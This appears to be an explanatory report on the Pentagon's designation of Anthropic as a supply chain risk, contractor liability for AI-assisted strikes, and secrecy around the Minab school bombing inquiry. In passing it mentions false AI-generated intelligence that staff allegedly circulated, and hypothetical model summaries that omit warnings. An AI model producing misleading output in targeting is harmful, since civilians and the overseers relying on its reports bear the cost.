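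On February 24 Hegseth told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" within three days. He threatened otherwise to designate it a supply chain risk, or possibly to use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly refused on February 26. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's products, and Hegseth announced the designation. He also barred military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic. The Pentagon gave itself up to six months to replace Claude, and the attack on Iran began on February 28.

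Anthropic sued in two courts because Hegseth had relied on two laws. In California it won a preliminary injunction in March and final judgment on most of its claims on August 27. The judge found that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its public criticism and had denied it a chance to respond beforehand. She also found that the designation was not covered by one of the two laws, which concerns sabotage or subversion by "an adversary".

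On September 25, the federal appeals court in Washington reached the opposite result under the second law, by two votes to one. That law covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the majority held that training a model to refuse certain tasks counts as manipulation, even without a bad motive. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the judges had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions" but said the law concerns "what Anthropic does, not why".

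By then the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the military version of Claude after deployment. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, reports that the majority thought it was enough that the company trained the model and could in theory supply updates. The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, did not think the law treated "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a supply chain risk, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

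The Pentagon can therefore keep removing Claude and stop contractors from using it in their work for the department, but the ruling does not bar Claude from the rest of the government. Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on October 13, and the government opposed the request on November 18. The court had not decided by November 20, when Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018.

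If the ruling stands, it could affect other suppliers. A company that openly builds limits into its model now risks exclusion even if it has good motives and has never interfered with an operation. Anthropic argues that this exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). Suppliers may respond by keeping their doubts about a product to themselves.

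### Should suppliers be able to limit military use?

Hegseth said that the president and the American people should decide the future of the armed forces, "not unelected tech executives". A good democratic argument for this is that voters can remove a president and Congress can question a defense secretary, but neither can dismiss the head of a software company. If every supplier set its own rules, a headquarters using 20 products might have 20 different lists of forbidden uses.

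Under Secretary Emil Michael, the Pentagon's negotiator, said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December 2025 that the military would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to a red line. The California court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any other role in operations, but an armed force could reasonably reject even this role, because a commander under missile attack can't wait for that call.

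The Pentagon could protect itself by buying from someone else. Amodei repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier, and Hegseth said he had many to choose from. A company that refuses to sell its product for one purpose does not gain control of the military by doing so. The democratic argument also supports a decision by Congress more strongly than it supports an "any lawful use" clause, which lets the Pentagon interpret the law in its own favor. Tillipman argues that Congress and the courts should settle these questions, because procurement rules were not designed for them.

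The California court's *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction* summarized the Pentagon's position as a claim that it, not a private company, must decide which functions are safe for its AI tools to perform. "Safe" can mean that a risk is acceptable, which elected officials are entitled to judge. It can also mean that a model makes few mistakes, which depends on evidence rather than on who holds office. Officials who insist on making this judgment should have to show what evidence they used. If they overrode a supplier's warning and the model then failed as the supplier had predicted, they would have a poor excuse.

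### Who answers when a permitted use goes wrong

The public debate has mostly been about who may limit how the military uses a product. It has paid little attention to who is responsible when the military uses a product as the contract allows and people die. Deciding who may set limits would not answer that question. People approved the Minab target, and the strike had nothing to do with surveillance of Americans, so as far as anyone has reported, neither of Anthropic's two restrictions would have prevented Claude's use in planning it.

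Suppose an officer asks a language model inside a targeting platform to summarize the file on the harbor compound. The file contains a report that a school has moved in, but the summary leaves it out, and the officer approves the strike. The law allows officers to use software for summaries, and the supplier's policy does not forbid it. The contract would still have to settle several things:

- who keeps the request and the model's answer
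- who must tell the developer about the error
- whether the developer must help investigate
- who can withdraw the model while the investigation continues
- who bears the cost

In the arrangement the California court described, no single party would have all the evidence. The developer knows how it trained the model but can't see the request. The platform company may know which documents its software passed to the model. The military has the request and its own test results, because the Pentagon and outside cloud companies evaluate each new version of Claude before approving it. Those tests make the Pentagon more responsible for choosing the model, but they aren't enough to establish why a particular summary went wrong.

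The published terms do little to clarify any of this. The OpenAI clauses that Tillipman quotes concern what the government may do, and OpenAI may end the agreement if the government breaks the terms, but not if the model makes a mistake. The "any lawful use" instruction gives the military permission without assigning responsibility for errors. The clearest reported term makes the government primarily responsible for Maven's data, but the public knows of it only from two unnamed people. The full agreements might cover warranties, investigations and costs, but they are not public. Separately, American law often protects military contractors from lawsuits by victims.

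A supplier can't take responsibility for a failure unless it can ask how the military used its product. During the dispute, Michael objected that an Anthropic executive had questioned a software vendor about Claude's use in a military operation. The Pentagon may have had good reason to withhold details of the operation, but it cited the questioning in a memo as evidence that Anthropic was a national security risk. The court could not tell from the record whether the executive had asked about legality, morality or Claude's ability to do the job.

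## Whether suppliers can be sued

The families of the Minab victims have no contract with Palantir or any other supplier, so they would have to sue under tort law, which lets people claim compensation for wrongful harm. In the United States this is mostly state law. A family would have to prove that the supplier owed their child a duty of care, that its product was defective or its staff careless, and that this caused the death. The claim could fail on causation alone. If the software displayed the target database correctly and an officer approved the site despite a warning, the company could argue that better software would not have prevented the death.

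Victims look to suppliers because they mostly cannot sue the US government. The Federal Tort Claims Act of 1946 allows some lawsuits over government employees' negligence, but not claims that arise in a foreign country or from wartime combat. The 1950 Supreme Court decision in *Feres v. United States* also bars American soldiers from suing the government for injuries suffered in the course of service. *Feres* does not automatically protect companies. In 2007 the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, refused to dismiss a suit against a contractor by the families of soldiers who died in its plane.

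Some families have gone to court in Iran. Tehran Times' *Tehran court opens hearing into Minab school bombing lawsuit against US* describes a claim against the US government, the president and Israeli leaders, none of whom appeared. An expert testified about Maven, but the claim was not against its maker. Tehran Times' *Iran holds trial in lawsuit filed by 100 victims of US-Israeli aggression* reports that the arms manufacturers Lockheed Martin and Raytheon received formal notice in a separate Iranian case brought by 100 people. According to Press TV's *Iran says lawsuits filed in US, four European countries over US attack* (2026), Iran says it has also submitted evidence to courts in the United States and four European countries. To collect from a company's property in the United States, the families would need an American court to recognize an Iranian judgment or hear the claim itself.

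### The helicopter hatch and the three-part test

The main defense for military suppliers comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Boyle v. United Technologies Corp* (1988). David Boyle, a Marine helicopter copilot, survived a crash off the coast of Virginia in 1983 but could not get out and drowned. His father argued that the escape hatch was badly designed because it opened outward, against the pressure of the water. A jury awarded him $725,000, and an appeals court overturned the award. By five votes to four, the justices held that federal law can override state tort law in such a case. A supplier is not liable for a design defect in military equipment if it meets three conditions:

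1. The United States approved reasonably precise specifications.
2. The equipment conformed to them.
3. The supplier warned the United States about dangers that it knew of and the government did not.

The government cannot be sued over its officials' policy choices, and the majority counted the design of military equipment as one of these, since it can involve trading safety for combat effectiveness. If juries could hold suppliers liable for following the government's design, suppliers would raise their prices and the government would pay for that liability. The first two conditions ensure that an official considered the feature in dispute. Without the third, a supplier might keep quiet about a danger to avoid losing the contract.

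The Court also described purchases that the defense would not cover. If an official orders stock helicopters by model number, the government has no real interest in which way their hatches open. If it orders an air conditioner and specifies only the cooling capacity, the manufacturer can provide that capacity and still include a safety feature that state law requires.

### Software with no final version

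Many software contracts resemble the order for the air conditioner. Suppose a contract requires a platform to "combine intelligence sources and recommend targets", and the supplier designs a screen that doesn't show how old each record is. The supplier can't say that the government chose to leave out the records' age. The supplier would have a much better defense if officers had reviewed that screen, discussed the missing date and approved the design to save space.

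Approval can also be superficial. Justice William Brennan, dissenting in *Boyle*, feared that a "rubber stamp" from an official who never noticed the defect would be enough to shield a supplier. Some lower courts have since required a more serious review. Even a serious review of a trained model has limits, because nobody specifies each of its billions of internal numbers. If officials require the model to recognize 90 percent of vehicles in a set of test images, they accept some errors but don't choose a design that produces any particular one. A supplier that sells nearly the same model to banks and hospitals also resembles the seller of stock helicopters.

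The second condition depends on which version the government approved. Suppose officials approve a platform in January, and a March update stops it from displaying warnings attached to old records. If staff rely on it in April and hit a school, the product no longer conforms to what was approved, unless someone in government also approved the update. Lawyers would need a record of what each version did and who approved it. They might also argue over whether a coding error is a design defect. The Congressional Research Service's *Tort Suits Against Federal Contractors* notes that lower courts have struggled with whether *Boyle* covers manufacturing defects, in which a product departs from its intended design.

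A supplier can more easily prove that its software met the specification when the government provided the data. Software that accurately displays a false record does what its specification requires, and under the reported terms for Maven the government is primarily responsible for the data. Conformity is harder to prove for an image model. The same code may recognize 90 percent of vehicles in a desert but far fewer in snow, so whether it conforms depends on whether the specification covers snow.

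Palantir did not need to warn the Pentagon that some target records were old, because the Pentagon had known this for years. But if Palantir employees knew that Centcom staff were relying on Maven to flag stale information, and the officials in charge did not know this, the company would have had a danger to report. Frequent software updates also create new dangers, so a warning at the time of sale may not be enough.

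The third condition covers only dangers the supplier knows about, so it discourages hiding defects but gives suppliers little reason to look for them. A company that tests its software on outdated records and finds a problem must disclose it or lose the defense, but it would have had nothing to disclose if it had never run the test.

### The airliner and the makers of Aegis

*Boyle* concerned a training flight. In suits over combat, suppliers have relied on the *combatant-activities exception*, the part of the Federal Tort Claims Act that keeps the government immune from claims arising from the military's combatant activities in time of war. The exception is written only for the government, but courts have used it to protect companies too.

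The leading example is the lawsuit over Iran Air Flight 655, which the USS Vincennes shot down in July 1988. The cruiser had crossed into Iranian waters and was firing on gunboats when the airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that both civilian and military planes used. The crew mistook the Airbus for an F-14 fighter. Relatives of the dead sued the United States for negligence. They also sued several companies that had helped build Aegis, the ship's computerized air-defense system, claiming that design defects had contributed to the mistake. Kahn and colleagues write that Aegis had identified the plane correctly. If so, the claim would have been hard to prove, but the case ended before trial.

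Judge Reinhardt (1992) wrote the opinion in *Koohi v. United States*, in which a federal appeals court dismissed both sets of claims. He rejected the argument that courts may never review military operations, but found that the exception protected the government even though Congress had not declared war. It was enough that the executive had deliberately engaged in a significant series of hostile encounters with another country's forces. The exception applied whether the military chose its target carefully or negligently. By this standard, the first day of the attack on Iran was almost certainly a "time of war".

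Reinhardt gave three reasons for the exception. Fear of lawsuits might make troops too cautious in battle. War harms so many innocent people that it would make little sense to compensate only the victims of negligence. Few Americans would want to punish service members for actions taken to protect their own lives. He then extended the protection to the makers of Aegis, because in combat neither the government nor its suppliers owe a duty of reasonable care to the people the military directs force against.

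These reasons are less convincing for a software company than for a ship's crew. A programmer who decides months before a war whether to display a record's age is not making a split-second decision under fire, and making the company pay would not punish anyone in uniform. The second reason does apply to companies, but it is also an argument against compensating almost any civilian harmed in a war.

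The Minab families could try to distinguish their case from *Koohi*. In explaining why the companies owed no duty, Reinhardt relied on the fact that the plane had left a partly military airport, flown near a combat zone and failed to identify itself to the ship. A school cannot identify itself by radio, and its pupils did nothing comparable. But the school stood beside a naval base, and US forces deliberately aimed their missiles at the building. A court that followed the broader reasoning in *Koohi* would probably dismiss the families' claim.

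American soldiers harmed by the same tool would have a better argument. Reinhardt accepted that Aegis may have been built partly to protect American service members, but thought it was certainly not built to protect people associated with the enemy. If a targeting program marked an American patrol as hostile, the soldiers could argue that the supplier owed them a duty of care that it did not owe an enemy.

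### What *Hencely* changed

In April 2026 the U.S. Supreme Court narrowed the protection from lawsuits for contractors in war zones in *Hencely v. Fluor Corp* (2026). Fluor provided services at Bagram Airfield in Afghanistan, where in 2016 a Taliban operative employed by one of its subcontractors set off a bomb that killed five people. Winston Hencely, a 20-year-old soldier who confronted the bomber, suffered permanent brain injuries. The Army found that Fluor was primarily to blame. Fluor's supervisors had let the man borrow tools he did not need, which he used to build the bomb, and had left him without an escort for nearly an hour.

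Lower courts dismissed Hencely's suit because the work was part of combatant activities under military command. The Supreme Court revived it by six votes to three. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote that state law gives way only if the suit challenges what can fairly be treated as the military's own decision. The Army had required Fluor to hire Afghans, but had not told it to leave this employee unsupervised. *No Orders, No Preemption* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes the ruling as replacing a categorical rule with an inquiry into the contractor's specific conduct.

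The new test makes the details of a complaint against a software supplier much more important. A family's claim that Centcom should have checked a newer image would fail because it would challenge a military decision. A claim would probably also fail if officers had knowingly chosen a version of the software that didn't check how old its records were. But suppose the contract required the platform to display warnings about old records and the supplier's update removed them. Displaying the warnings would have satisfied both the contract and state law, so the two would not conflict.

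Palantir's account of its role could help either side. Its executive Louis Mosley said it was "not our role to decide life or death", according to International Business Times. That supports the claim that any strike was the military's decision, but it does not turn the company's decisions about its software into military decisions.

The Supreme Court did not mention *Koohi* in *Hencely*, so lower courts will have to decide how much of it still applies. Thomas rejected the idea that applying state tort law to combat always conflicts with federal interests, and that idea is close to the reasoning that protected the makers of Aegis. But *Hencely* involved an American soldier and a company that had allegedly disobeyed the Army. A judge could still hold that a supplier owes no duty of care to people harmed by an authorized strike. *Hencely* therefore probably helps soldiers more than it helps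 the families of foreign civilians.

Justice Samuel Alito, dissenting, warned that a contractor would defend itself by blaming the military, which could not be sued and would be an "empty chair" in the courtroom. Jurors would then have to judge wartime policy anyway. He added that under South Carolina's rules, the contractor might have to pay all the compensatory damages even if the military was also negligent. If a jury found the military 90 percent to blame for a $10 million loss and the supplier 10 percent, the supplier could still owe the full $10 million, which would be unfair. Alito also noted that some courts apply the law of the place where the injury happened, so an American jury could apply Iranian law in a case over Minab.

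### Evidence that no court may see

A claim that survives these defenses may still fail for lack of evidence. Under the *state-secrets privilege*, the government can keep information out of a lawsuit if disclosing it would endanger national security. The head of the responsible department must formally claim the privilege, and a judge decides whether to accept it. The government can claim the privilege even when it is not a party to the case.

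The case continues without the secret evidence where possible. A court dismisses it if the plaintiff can't prove the claim without that evidence, or if the supplier needs it to present a valid defense. In 1987 Iraqi missiles killed 37 sailors on the American frigate USS Stark, and the estate of one of them sued the makers of Phalanx, the ship's automated anti-missile gun. A federal appeals court upheld the dismissal in 1991 because the estate could not show what had gone wrong without classified information about the weapon and the ship's orders.

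A suit over Maven would probably run into the same problem. The family would need the target record, the software version, the warnings shown on the screen and a record of what the approving officer did. Palantir would need much of the same evidence to show that it had met the three conditions in *Boyle*. Secrecy can hurt companies as well. In 2011, the Supreme Court refused relief to both the government and its contractors in a dispute over a canceled Navy stealth aircraft, because it could not resolve the contractors' defense without exposing secrets.

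The government has good reasons to protect information that would help an enemy evade surveillance, but the state secrets privilege can also protect officials from embarrassment. The Supreme Court established its modern form in 1953, in a suit by the widows of three civilians killed when an Air Force bomber crashed while testing secret equipment. The accident report, declassified decades later, described maintenance failures and gave no details of the equipment. A judge can reduce the risk of such misuse by reading the disputed documents in private, which the justices chose not to do in 1953. Alito noted in *Hencely* that the government treats the privilege as a last resort, though it had not ruled out using it in that case.

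### Who pays, and who looks for defects

The government can also agree to cover a supplier's losses, which is called an *indemnity*. This moves the cost from the company to taxpayers but doesn't stop a family from suing or winning. Officials generally can't promise unlimited sums that Congress has not approved, but a 1958 statute, Public Law 85-804, lets the Pentagon indemnify contractors against risks the contract defines as unusually hazardous or nuclear. The standard clause excludes losses caused by the willful misconduct or bad faith of the company's senior officials. Outsiders can't tell whether the Maven agreements include an indemnity. Congress has been reluctant to go further. Brennan listed several bills from 1979 to 1987 that would have indemnified government contractors or limited their liability, none of which had become law.

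Supporters of immunity argue that it protects both military judgment and the supply of equipment. In *Hencely*, retired senior officers told the Court that without immunity, contractors would have to weigh a commander's needs against what a jury might decide years later. A small company might refuse the work, while a large one might add so many warnings to protect itself that officers stopped reading them. Bloomberg Law's *Battlefield Contractors Confront Risks After High Court Ruling* (2026) reports that contractors were expected to reconsider their prices and approach to risk after the decision.

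Brennan replied in *Boyle* that liability can save the government money by preventing accidents. Suppose a flaw in a targeting program has a 1 percent chance each year of leading to a $50 million judgment, and fixing it would cost $200,000. The expected cost of leaving the flaw is $500,000 a year, so a company that can be sued should fix it, even if it adds the $200,000 to its price. A company with immunity or a full indemnity saves money by doing nothing, unless its customer finds the flaw and insists on a repair.

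Suppliers have a strong argument for immunity when officials understood a danger and accepted it for a military reason, because a jury would be second-guessing the officials' decision. The argument is weak if the supplier created a defect that nobody in government knew about. The rulings in *Boyle* and *Hencely* roughly follow this distinction, but courts can apply it only if they can find out what the officials knew.

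## How secrecy hides who was responsible

A judge deciding whether a supplier deserves immunity needs to know what officials knew before a strike. Members of Congress, reporters and the families of the dead need to know too, but the military keeps most of that information secret. People with access can release the parts that help them, and anyone they blame may be unable to reply without breaking the law.

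### The double black box

Engineers call a system a black box if people can see its inputs and outputs but not how it works. In *The Double Black Box*, a Just Security essay that previews her 2025 book of the same name, the legal scholar Ashley Deeks applies the term to both national security decisions and AI. National security decisions are a black box because officials classify so much and because Congress and the courts have trouble checking the executive. Many AI systems are one because their users and even their programmers often can't tell how the system reached a result. An agency that uses such a system in secret work creates a *double black box*, in which outsiders can't see how officials made a decision and the officials themselves don't fully understand it.

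Suppose an image model labels a farmer's truck as a missile launcher and a drone destroys the truck. Because the file on the strike is classified, the farmer can't find out whether software was involved. A military lawyer with the right clearance can, but if she asks why the model mislabeled the truck, she may get only a confidence score. Declassifying the file would tell the farmer what the lawyer knows, but neither would know why the model was wrong.

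*Peering into the 'Double Black Box' of National Security and AI* (Patel, 2025), a review of the book, summarizes how secrecy hinders the people who are supposed to check the executive. Government lawyers will struggle to trace the data behind an algorithm, especially if a contractor trained it. Legislators may not know whether an autonomous system played a part in civilian deaths, so they may not know which incidents to investigate.

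At Minab, secrecy seems to be a much bigger obstacle to finding out who was responsible than the difficulty of explaining AI. The false entry was a function code that anyone with access could read. The main open questions are who reviewed the entry, who saw a warning and who approved the site, and people inside the military can look up at least some of the answers. Better explanations of neural networks would help only if a trained model had moved the site up the list, and no one has reported that.

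### What an outsider would need to see

To find out who was responsible for a strike on the wrong building, an investigator has to trace the building's description from the database to the order to fire, which requires at least six kinds of record.

| Record | What it could show | Why outsiders usually can't see it |
|---|---|---|
| History of the database entry | Who described the site, who reviewed it and from what source | Classified |
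| Software version and settings | What the program could detect and which warnings it could display | Classified, and often a trade secret as well |
| Recommendation | Whether software proposed the site, and what the user saw | Classified if the software saved it, otherwise never created |
| Reviewer's actions | What the reviewer opened, checked and questioned | Computer logs are classified, and reviewers may never write down their reasons |
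| Approval | Who approved the strike, and despite which warnings | Classified |
| Contract | Who had to check the data, report defects and keep logs | Commercially confidential, and sometimes partly classified |

The Freedom of Information Act lets anyone request federal records, but it exempts properly classified material and confidential business information. A request also can't recover details that nobody recorded. The log may show only a time and a click on "approve", whether the reviewer compared the site with a recent photograph or only glanced at the file. Some proposals for better logs are meant to fix this.

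The account of Minab omits what each person saw. The statement that planners used outdated intelligence would be true whether a senior officer dismissed a warning about this site or approved a batch of flagged sites without seeing which ones they were. A log of what appeared on each screen could show which happened, and investigators may already know, since they examined computer logs.

Secrecy can also hurt people who did their jobs properly. If the analyst who recognized the school in 2019 filed a correct report, that person can't publish it. If Palantir's contract left data checking to the government, the company can't easily prove it in public.

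### The Minab report

Admiral Cooper, who ordered the Pentagon's inquiry, told Congress in May that he was committed to transparency, the Los Angeles Times reports. By then the investigators had submitted their report to his command. In June a reporter asked President Trump whether anyone in his administration would be held accountable. He replied that he "could have a report for you tomorrow", according to Military Times' *Senate eyes Hegseth travel cuts without probes into Iran school bombing* (2026).

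On July 13, more than two dozen Democratic senators, led by Kirsten Gillibrand, asked for the findings within a week and for a plan to prevent a repetition. Their letter said there was "no justification for withholding an unclassified accounting of what happened", as Stewart and Ali (2026) report in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*. A Pentagon official said the investigation was ongoing, and an official said the same in October.

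Officials involved in the inquiry, however, said in September that the report had been all but complete for several months. Both descriptions could be true, because senior officers and lawyers may still have to review a finished draft and can send it back. But according to a Bloomberg story carried by The Straits Times, advisers to Hegseth told some Pentagon staff that they intended to hold the report until after the November 3 midterm elections at the earliest.

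The sources for this were anonymous and said nobody had made a final decision on timing. If they are right, national security doesn't explain that part of the delay, since information that would help Iran on November 2 would help it just as much on November 4. The Pentagon still hadn't released the report by early December, a month after the vote, so the election can't fully explain the delay either.

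In July CNN reported that the military had also delayed a standard intelligence review of the strike, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. The review would be an obvious place to ask how a false entry lasted so long, and the delay makes it more likely that people will leave their jobs or forget details before anyone questions them.

Members of Congress have tried to force the report out through the annual defense bill. The House Armed Services Committee's version includes a requirement, introduced by Representative Sara Jacobs, that the Pentagon give the committee the final report within 30 days of completing it. But the Pentagon decides when the report is complete, so the 30 days don't begin as long as officials call the investigation ongoing.

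The Senate committee's version would limit Hegseth to 25 percent of his travel budget until the committee receives the Minab investigation, three others on strikes in Yemen, and other overdue material. This provision is the stronger one because calling the inquiry unfinished would not restore his travel money, although he could travel less. Under either provision, the Pentagon could send a committee a classified report, and the members who read it might still be unable to tell the public who approved the strike.

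Neither provision is law. The House passed its bill on July 22 by 219 votes to 206, but a Senate vote to begin debate had failed eight days earlier, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. As of December 4, negotiators had not published a final text. Richman (2026) reports in *Thune Kicks Off Process For Senate Vote On Megabill That Includes NDAA* that the Senate majority leader, John Thune, said it might appear that weekend as part of a larger package to fund the government beyond December 11. Some Democrats also want the package to cut off money for the war, so negotiators could drop the Minab provisions as part of a deal on that larger dispute.

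If they do, the new Congress can try again. Democrats won both chambers in November and will take control of the committees on January 3, 2027, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026). Jack Reed, who signed the July letter, is in line to lead the Senate Armed Services Committee. Committee leaders can call officials to testify, and committees can subpoena documents, though the executive can resist for months or years.

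### The inspector general and the missing data

On May 13 the Pentagon's inspector general, its internal watchdog, issued *Evaluation of the DoW’s Implementation of the Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response* (Department of War OIG, 2026). "Department of War" is the administration's name for the Defense Department. The evaluation covers the Pentagon's 2022 plan to prevent, track and respond to civilian casualties.

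Stars and Stripes (2026) reports that the inspector general found officials had made progress until early 2025, including setting up a steering committee and a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence. After that, the Army secretary and the acting under secretary for policy proposed major changes. Hegseth never announced a decision on them, but meetings stopped, staff left or moved to other jobs, and some funding ended.

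When officials wind down a program without a formal decision, there is no order with a name on it. Anyone who later asks why Centcom's civilian-harm team had one person left will find proposals, budget changes and departures, but perhaps no document in which someone accepted the risk. Reporters have supplied some of the missing information. Rose and Allam (2026) report in *Top Commanders Told Hegseth Not to Cut Civilian Protection Program, Poll Showed* that Hegseth polled top commanders in 2025 and all of them wanted to keep the program intact. By August 2026 the department was considering restoring part of it.

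People disagree about what the evaluation proves. The inspector general wrote that the department "may not comply" with its own civilian-harm policy, which federal law requires. Representative Adam Smith told Army leaders at a hearing that they were "in violation of the law right now", according to Military Times' *Congress clashes with Pentagon over civilian harm reduction program* (2026). Army Secretary Dan Driscoll replied that reorganization had caused some of the disruption and that the Pentagon remained committed to reducing civilian harm. His explanation is hard to reconcile with the department's May 2025 request that Congress repeal the law requiring the center.

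Of all the cuts, the one to data may make it hardest to find out who was responsible. The Intercept (2026) reports that the military stopped funding a database that tracked civilian harm. That same week, the commander of the war in Iran said the United States had no means of corroborating reports of strikes on hospitals and schools. A shared database can't replace an investigation, but it lets staff match a report of deaths with a strike at that place and time. Without it, they may never open an investigation, and declassifying records later can't recover data that nobody collected. The former head of harm assessments at the center called the evaluation a "whitewash" that played down the damage.

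The center's remaining employees also said they were not allowed to investigate incidents such as Minab, according to The New Republic's *Hegseth Swapped Key Pentagon Office for AI Before Iran War*. These specialists had no part in approving the target, so a conflict of interest doesn't explain keeping them out, though such a conflict can be a good reason to leave an inquiry to an officer from outside the office concerned.

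Even a well-staffed inquiry may not be able to establish what the software did. According to Oliverio, a witness at the congressional hearing on September 16 testified that the military has limited ability to tell whether AI contributed to an error. If so, when an official says there is no evidence that AI contributed to a strike, the reason may be that nobody could have found any. The House defense bill would set up a program to track AI incidents across the department, which could help if staff can recognize them.

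The casualty report that Congress requires each year doesn't supply the missing information. The latest, released in August, acknowledges 153 civilian deaths in 2025, all from three strikes in Yemen, according to CBS News' *U.S. military operations killed 153 civilians last year, Pentagon says*. The military made no site visits and interviewed nobody, relying on intelligence, images and public reports. It was still assessing 15 other incidents in Yemen. Airwars, a British organization that tracks civilian deaths, had counted at least 258 deaths in the same campaign. *2025 Civilian Casualties Report Reveals U.S. Civilian Protection Gaps* (Zahn, 2026) likewise concludes that the military has not accounted for dozens of victims.

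### Maven in Somalia

In November 2026 Airwars tried to estimate from public information how early AI had affected civilians. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) takes the date of Maven's arrival in Somalia from the journalist Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*. Manson reports that the Pentagon introduced the software's image-recognition models there in December 2017, at an air base used by US special forces. American forces had already been fighting the Islamist group Al Shabaab in Somalia for about a decade.

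Airwars found that civilian harm in Somalia increased after the software arrived, and found no evidence that AI had reduced it. This does not support the claim by officials and suppliers that AI makes strikes more precise. It also does not show that the software caused deaths, because the increase has other possible explanations.

In March 2017, nine months before Maven arrived, President Trump signed a directive that treated parts of Somalia as areas of active hostilities. Until then, US forces could attack only suspected members of Al Shabaab who threatened the United States. Under the new rules, they could kill anyone they judged to be a member, with less coordination between agencies, according to The Nation's *Inside the Secretive US Air Campaign In Somalia*. Looser rules could increase civilian deaths with or without AI.

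Looser rules also allow more strikes, so total deaths can rise even if software makes each strike less likely to go wrong. The comparison can also fail to reveal a real danger. Suppose a force carries out 40 strikes a year, one in ten of which kills a civilian, and software guides five of them but doubles their error rate. The expected number of deadly errors then rises from 4 to 4.5 a year, an increase too small to distinguish from chance.

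The number of civilian deaths is uncertain too. Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* lists 302 declared US actions since 2007 and estimates that they killed between 91 and 167 civilians, while US forces have confirmed five. In early 2020, Airwars estimated 71 to 139 deaths and the official count was two, according to The Intercept's *New Data Shows the U.S. Military Is Severely Undercounting Civilian Casualties* (2020). Five confirmed deaths in almost two decades are too few to show any trend, so a study has to rely on local reports, but these can improve or worsen as more people pay attention to a war.

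Information about which strikes in Iraq and Syria used Maven is still classified, and Airwars had only dates to go on for Somalia as well. If researchers knew which strikes used the software, they could compare them with strikes carried out without it under the same rules in the same months. To link a particular death to Maven, they would also need to know what the program detected, what the staff concluded from it and whether the staff would have attacked anyway.

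The public learned only in 2026, from Manson's book, that Maven had played a part in an October 2019 attack in Syria. During the raid that killed the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed. The ground commander called in an attack, which killed two men and tore the right arm off a third, a farm laborer named Barakat, who said they were driving home from work at an olive press.

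If that account is right, the software was a cause of the deaths, because the car might have gone unnoticed without it. But the software was apparently correct that a vehicle was there. Somebody then had to decide that the people inside were a threat, and if Barakat is telling the truth, that decision was the mistake. An official who said only that "the AI worked" or "the AI found the target" would conceal that decision. The military rejected Barakat's claim and never released the results of a second review.

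### What secrecy protects

There are good reasons to keep much of this information secret. A target file can reveal what a satellite can see, how often it passes overhead and whose phone calls an agency intercepts. If an enemy learned that an image model often failed to recognize launchers under camouflage nets, it would hide more launchers that way. Iran could use a list of the oldest records in the target database to decide where to hide things. Witnesses may also speak more openly if their statements won't be published, and people whom investigators have only begun to suspect deserve some protection from public blame.

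These reasons justify hiding particular details, but they are much weaker grounds for hiding everything about Minab. Anyone can buy satellite images that show the school. An unclassified summary could state the rank of the officer who approved the site, whether that officer saw a warning and whether anyone ordered formal target vetting, without describing a sensor or an informant. Later in the year of the Belgrade embassy bombing, the CIA's director explained in public how an officer had misused three maps and why the databases hadn't exposed the error.

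The Pentagon has also produced an unclassified report on another disaster in this war, the drone attack that killed six American soldiers in Kuwait. The report is heavily redacted and runs to nearly 400 pages. CBS News' *Army investigation defends handling of deadly Iranian drone strike after criticism* reports that the Army briefed at least three of the families in mid-November, and that one briefing lasted about three hours. The families were dissatisfied and the Army hasn't published the report, but these families have received far more information than the families in Minab. Explaining how a force chooses targets may give away more than explaining a failed defense, which is a reason to redact more heavily but not to withhold everything.

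Secrecy can cause mistakes as well as hide them. Deeks writes in Just Security that it can encourage sloppiness and groupthink even among well-meaning officials, because people with a different point of view never see the work. Someone from outside the targeting staff might have recognized the painted yard at Minab as a school yard.

### Review by people with clearances

If the public can't see the records, people with security clearances can review them on its behalf. In September, three Democratic senators asked for such a review after press reports about Minab and about a canceled military operation. In the second case, intelligence staff had allegedly circulated false AI-generated information. According to Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures*, the senators wanted inspectors general to have unrestricted access to both cases and to publish more of their findings.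 All three senators hold leading positions on committees that oversee defense or intelligence, yet their letter cited press reports for both incidents. This is the problem Deeks describes, in which legislators may not know what to investigate until someone leaks it.

An inspector general can read classified logs and interview the people who used the software. That could uncover most of what is unknown about Minab, where the missing facts are mainly about people. But the office can only recommend changes or discipline, and the public may not even learn what it recommended. One evaluation of a classified program has 14 open recommendations, but in its listing the Department of War OIG says only that the report is classified.

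The independence of the Pentagon's inspector general is another concern. President Trump's administration dismissed the inspector general in early 2025, and the successor's past ties to the administration have raised doubts, according to Just Security's analysis of the May evaluation. But that evaluation criticized the Pentagon, which is some evidence that the office's staff can still do independent work.

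Congressional committees have more power, because they can withhold money and question officials in public. But they depend on the Pentagon for information. According to *Пентагон засекретил ущерб от иранских ударов даже для Конгресса*, the Azerbaijani outlet Minval Politika's summary of a report in The Atlantic, the Pentagon refused to let two senators, one from each party, visit a damaged US base in Qatar in October. It also did not answer questions from Congress's budget office. Centcom counts about 60 briefings, calls and other contacts with Congress over the year. Officials choose what to present in a briefing, but a committee with the logs could check what they said.

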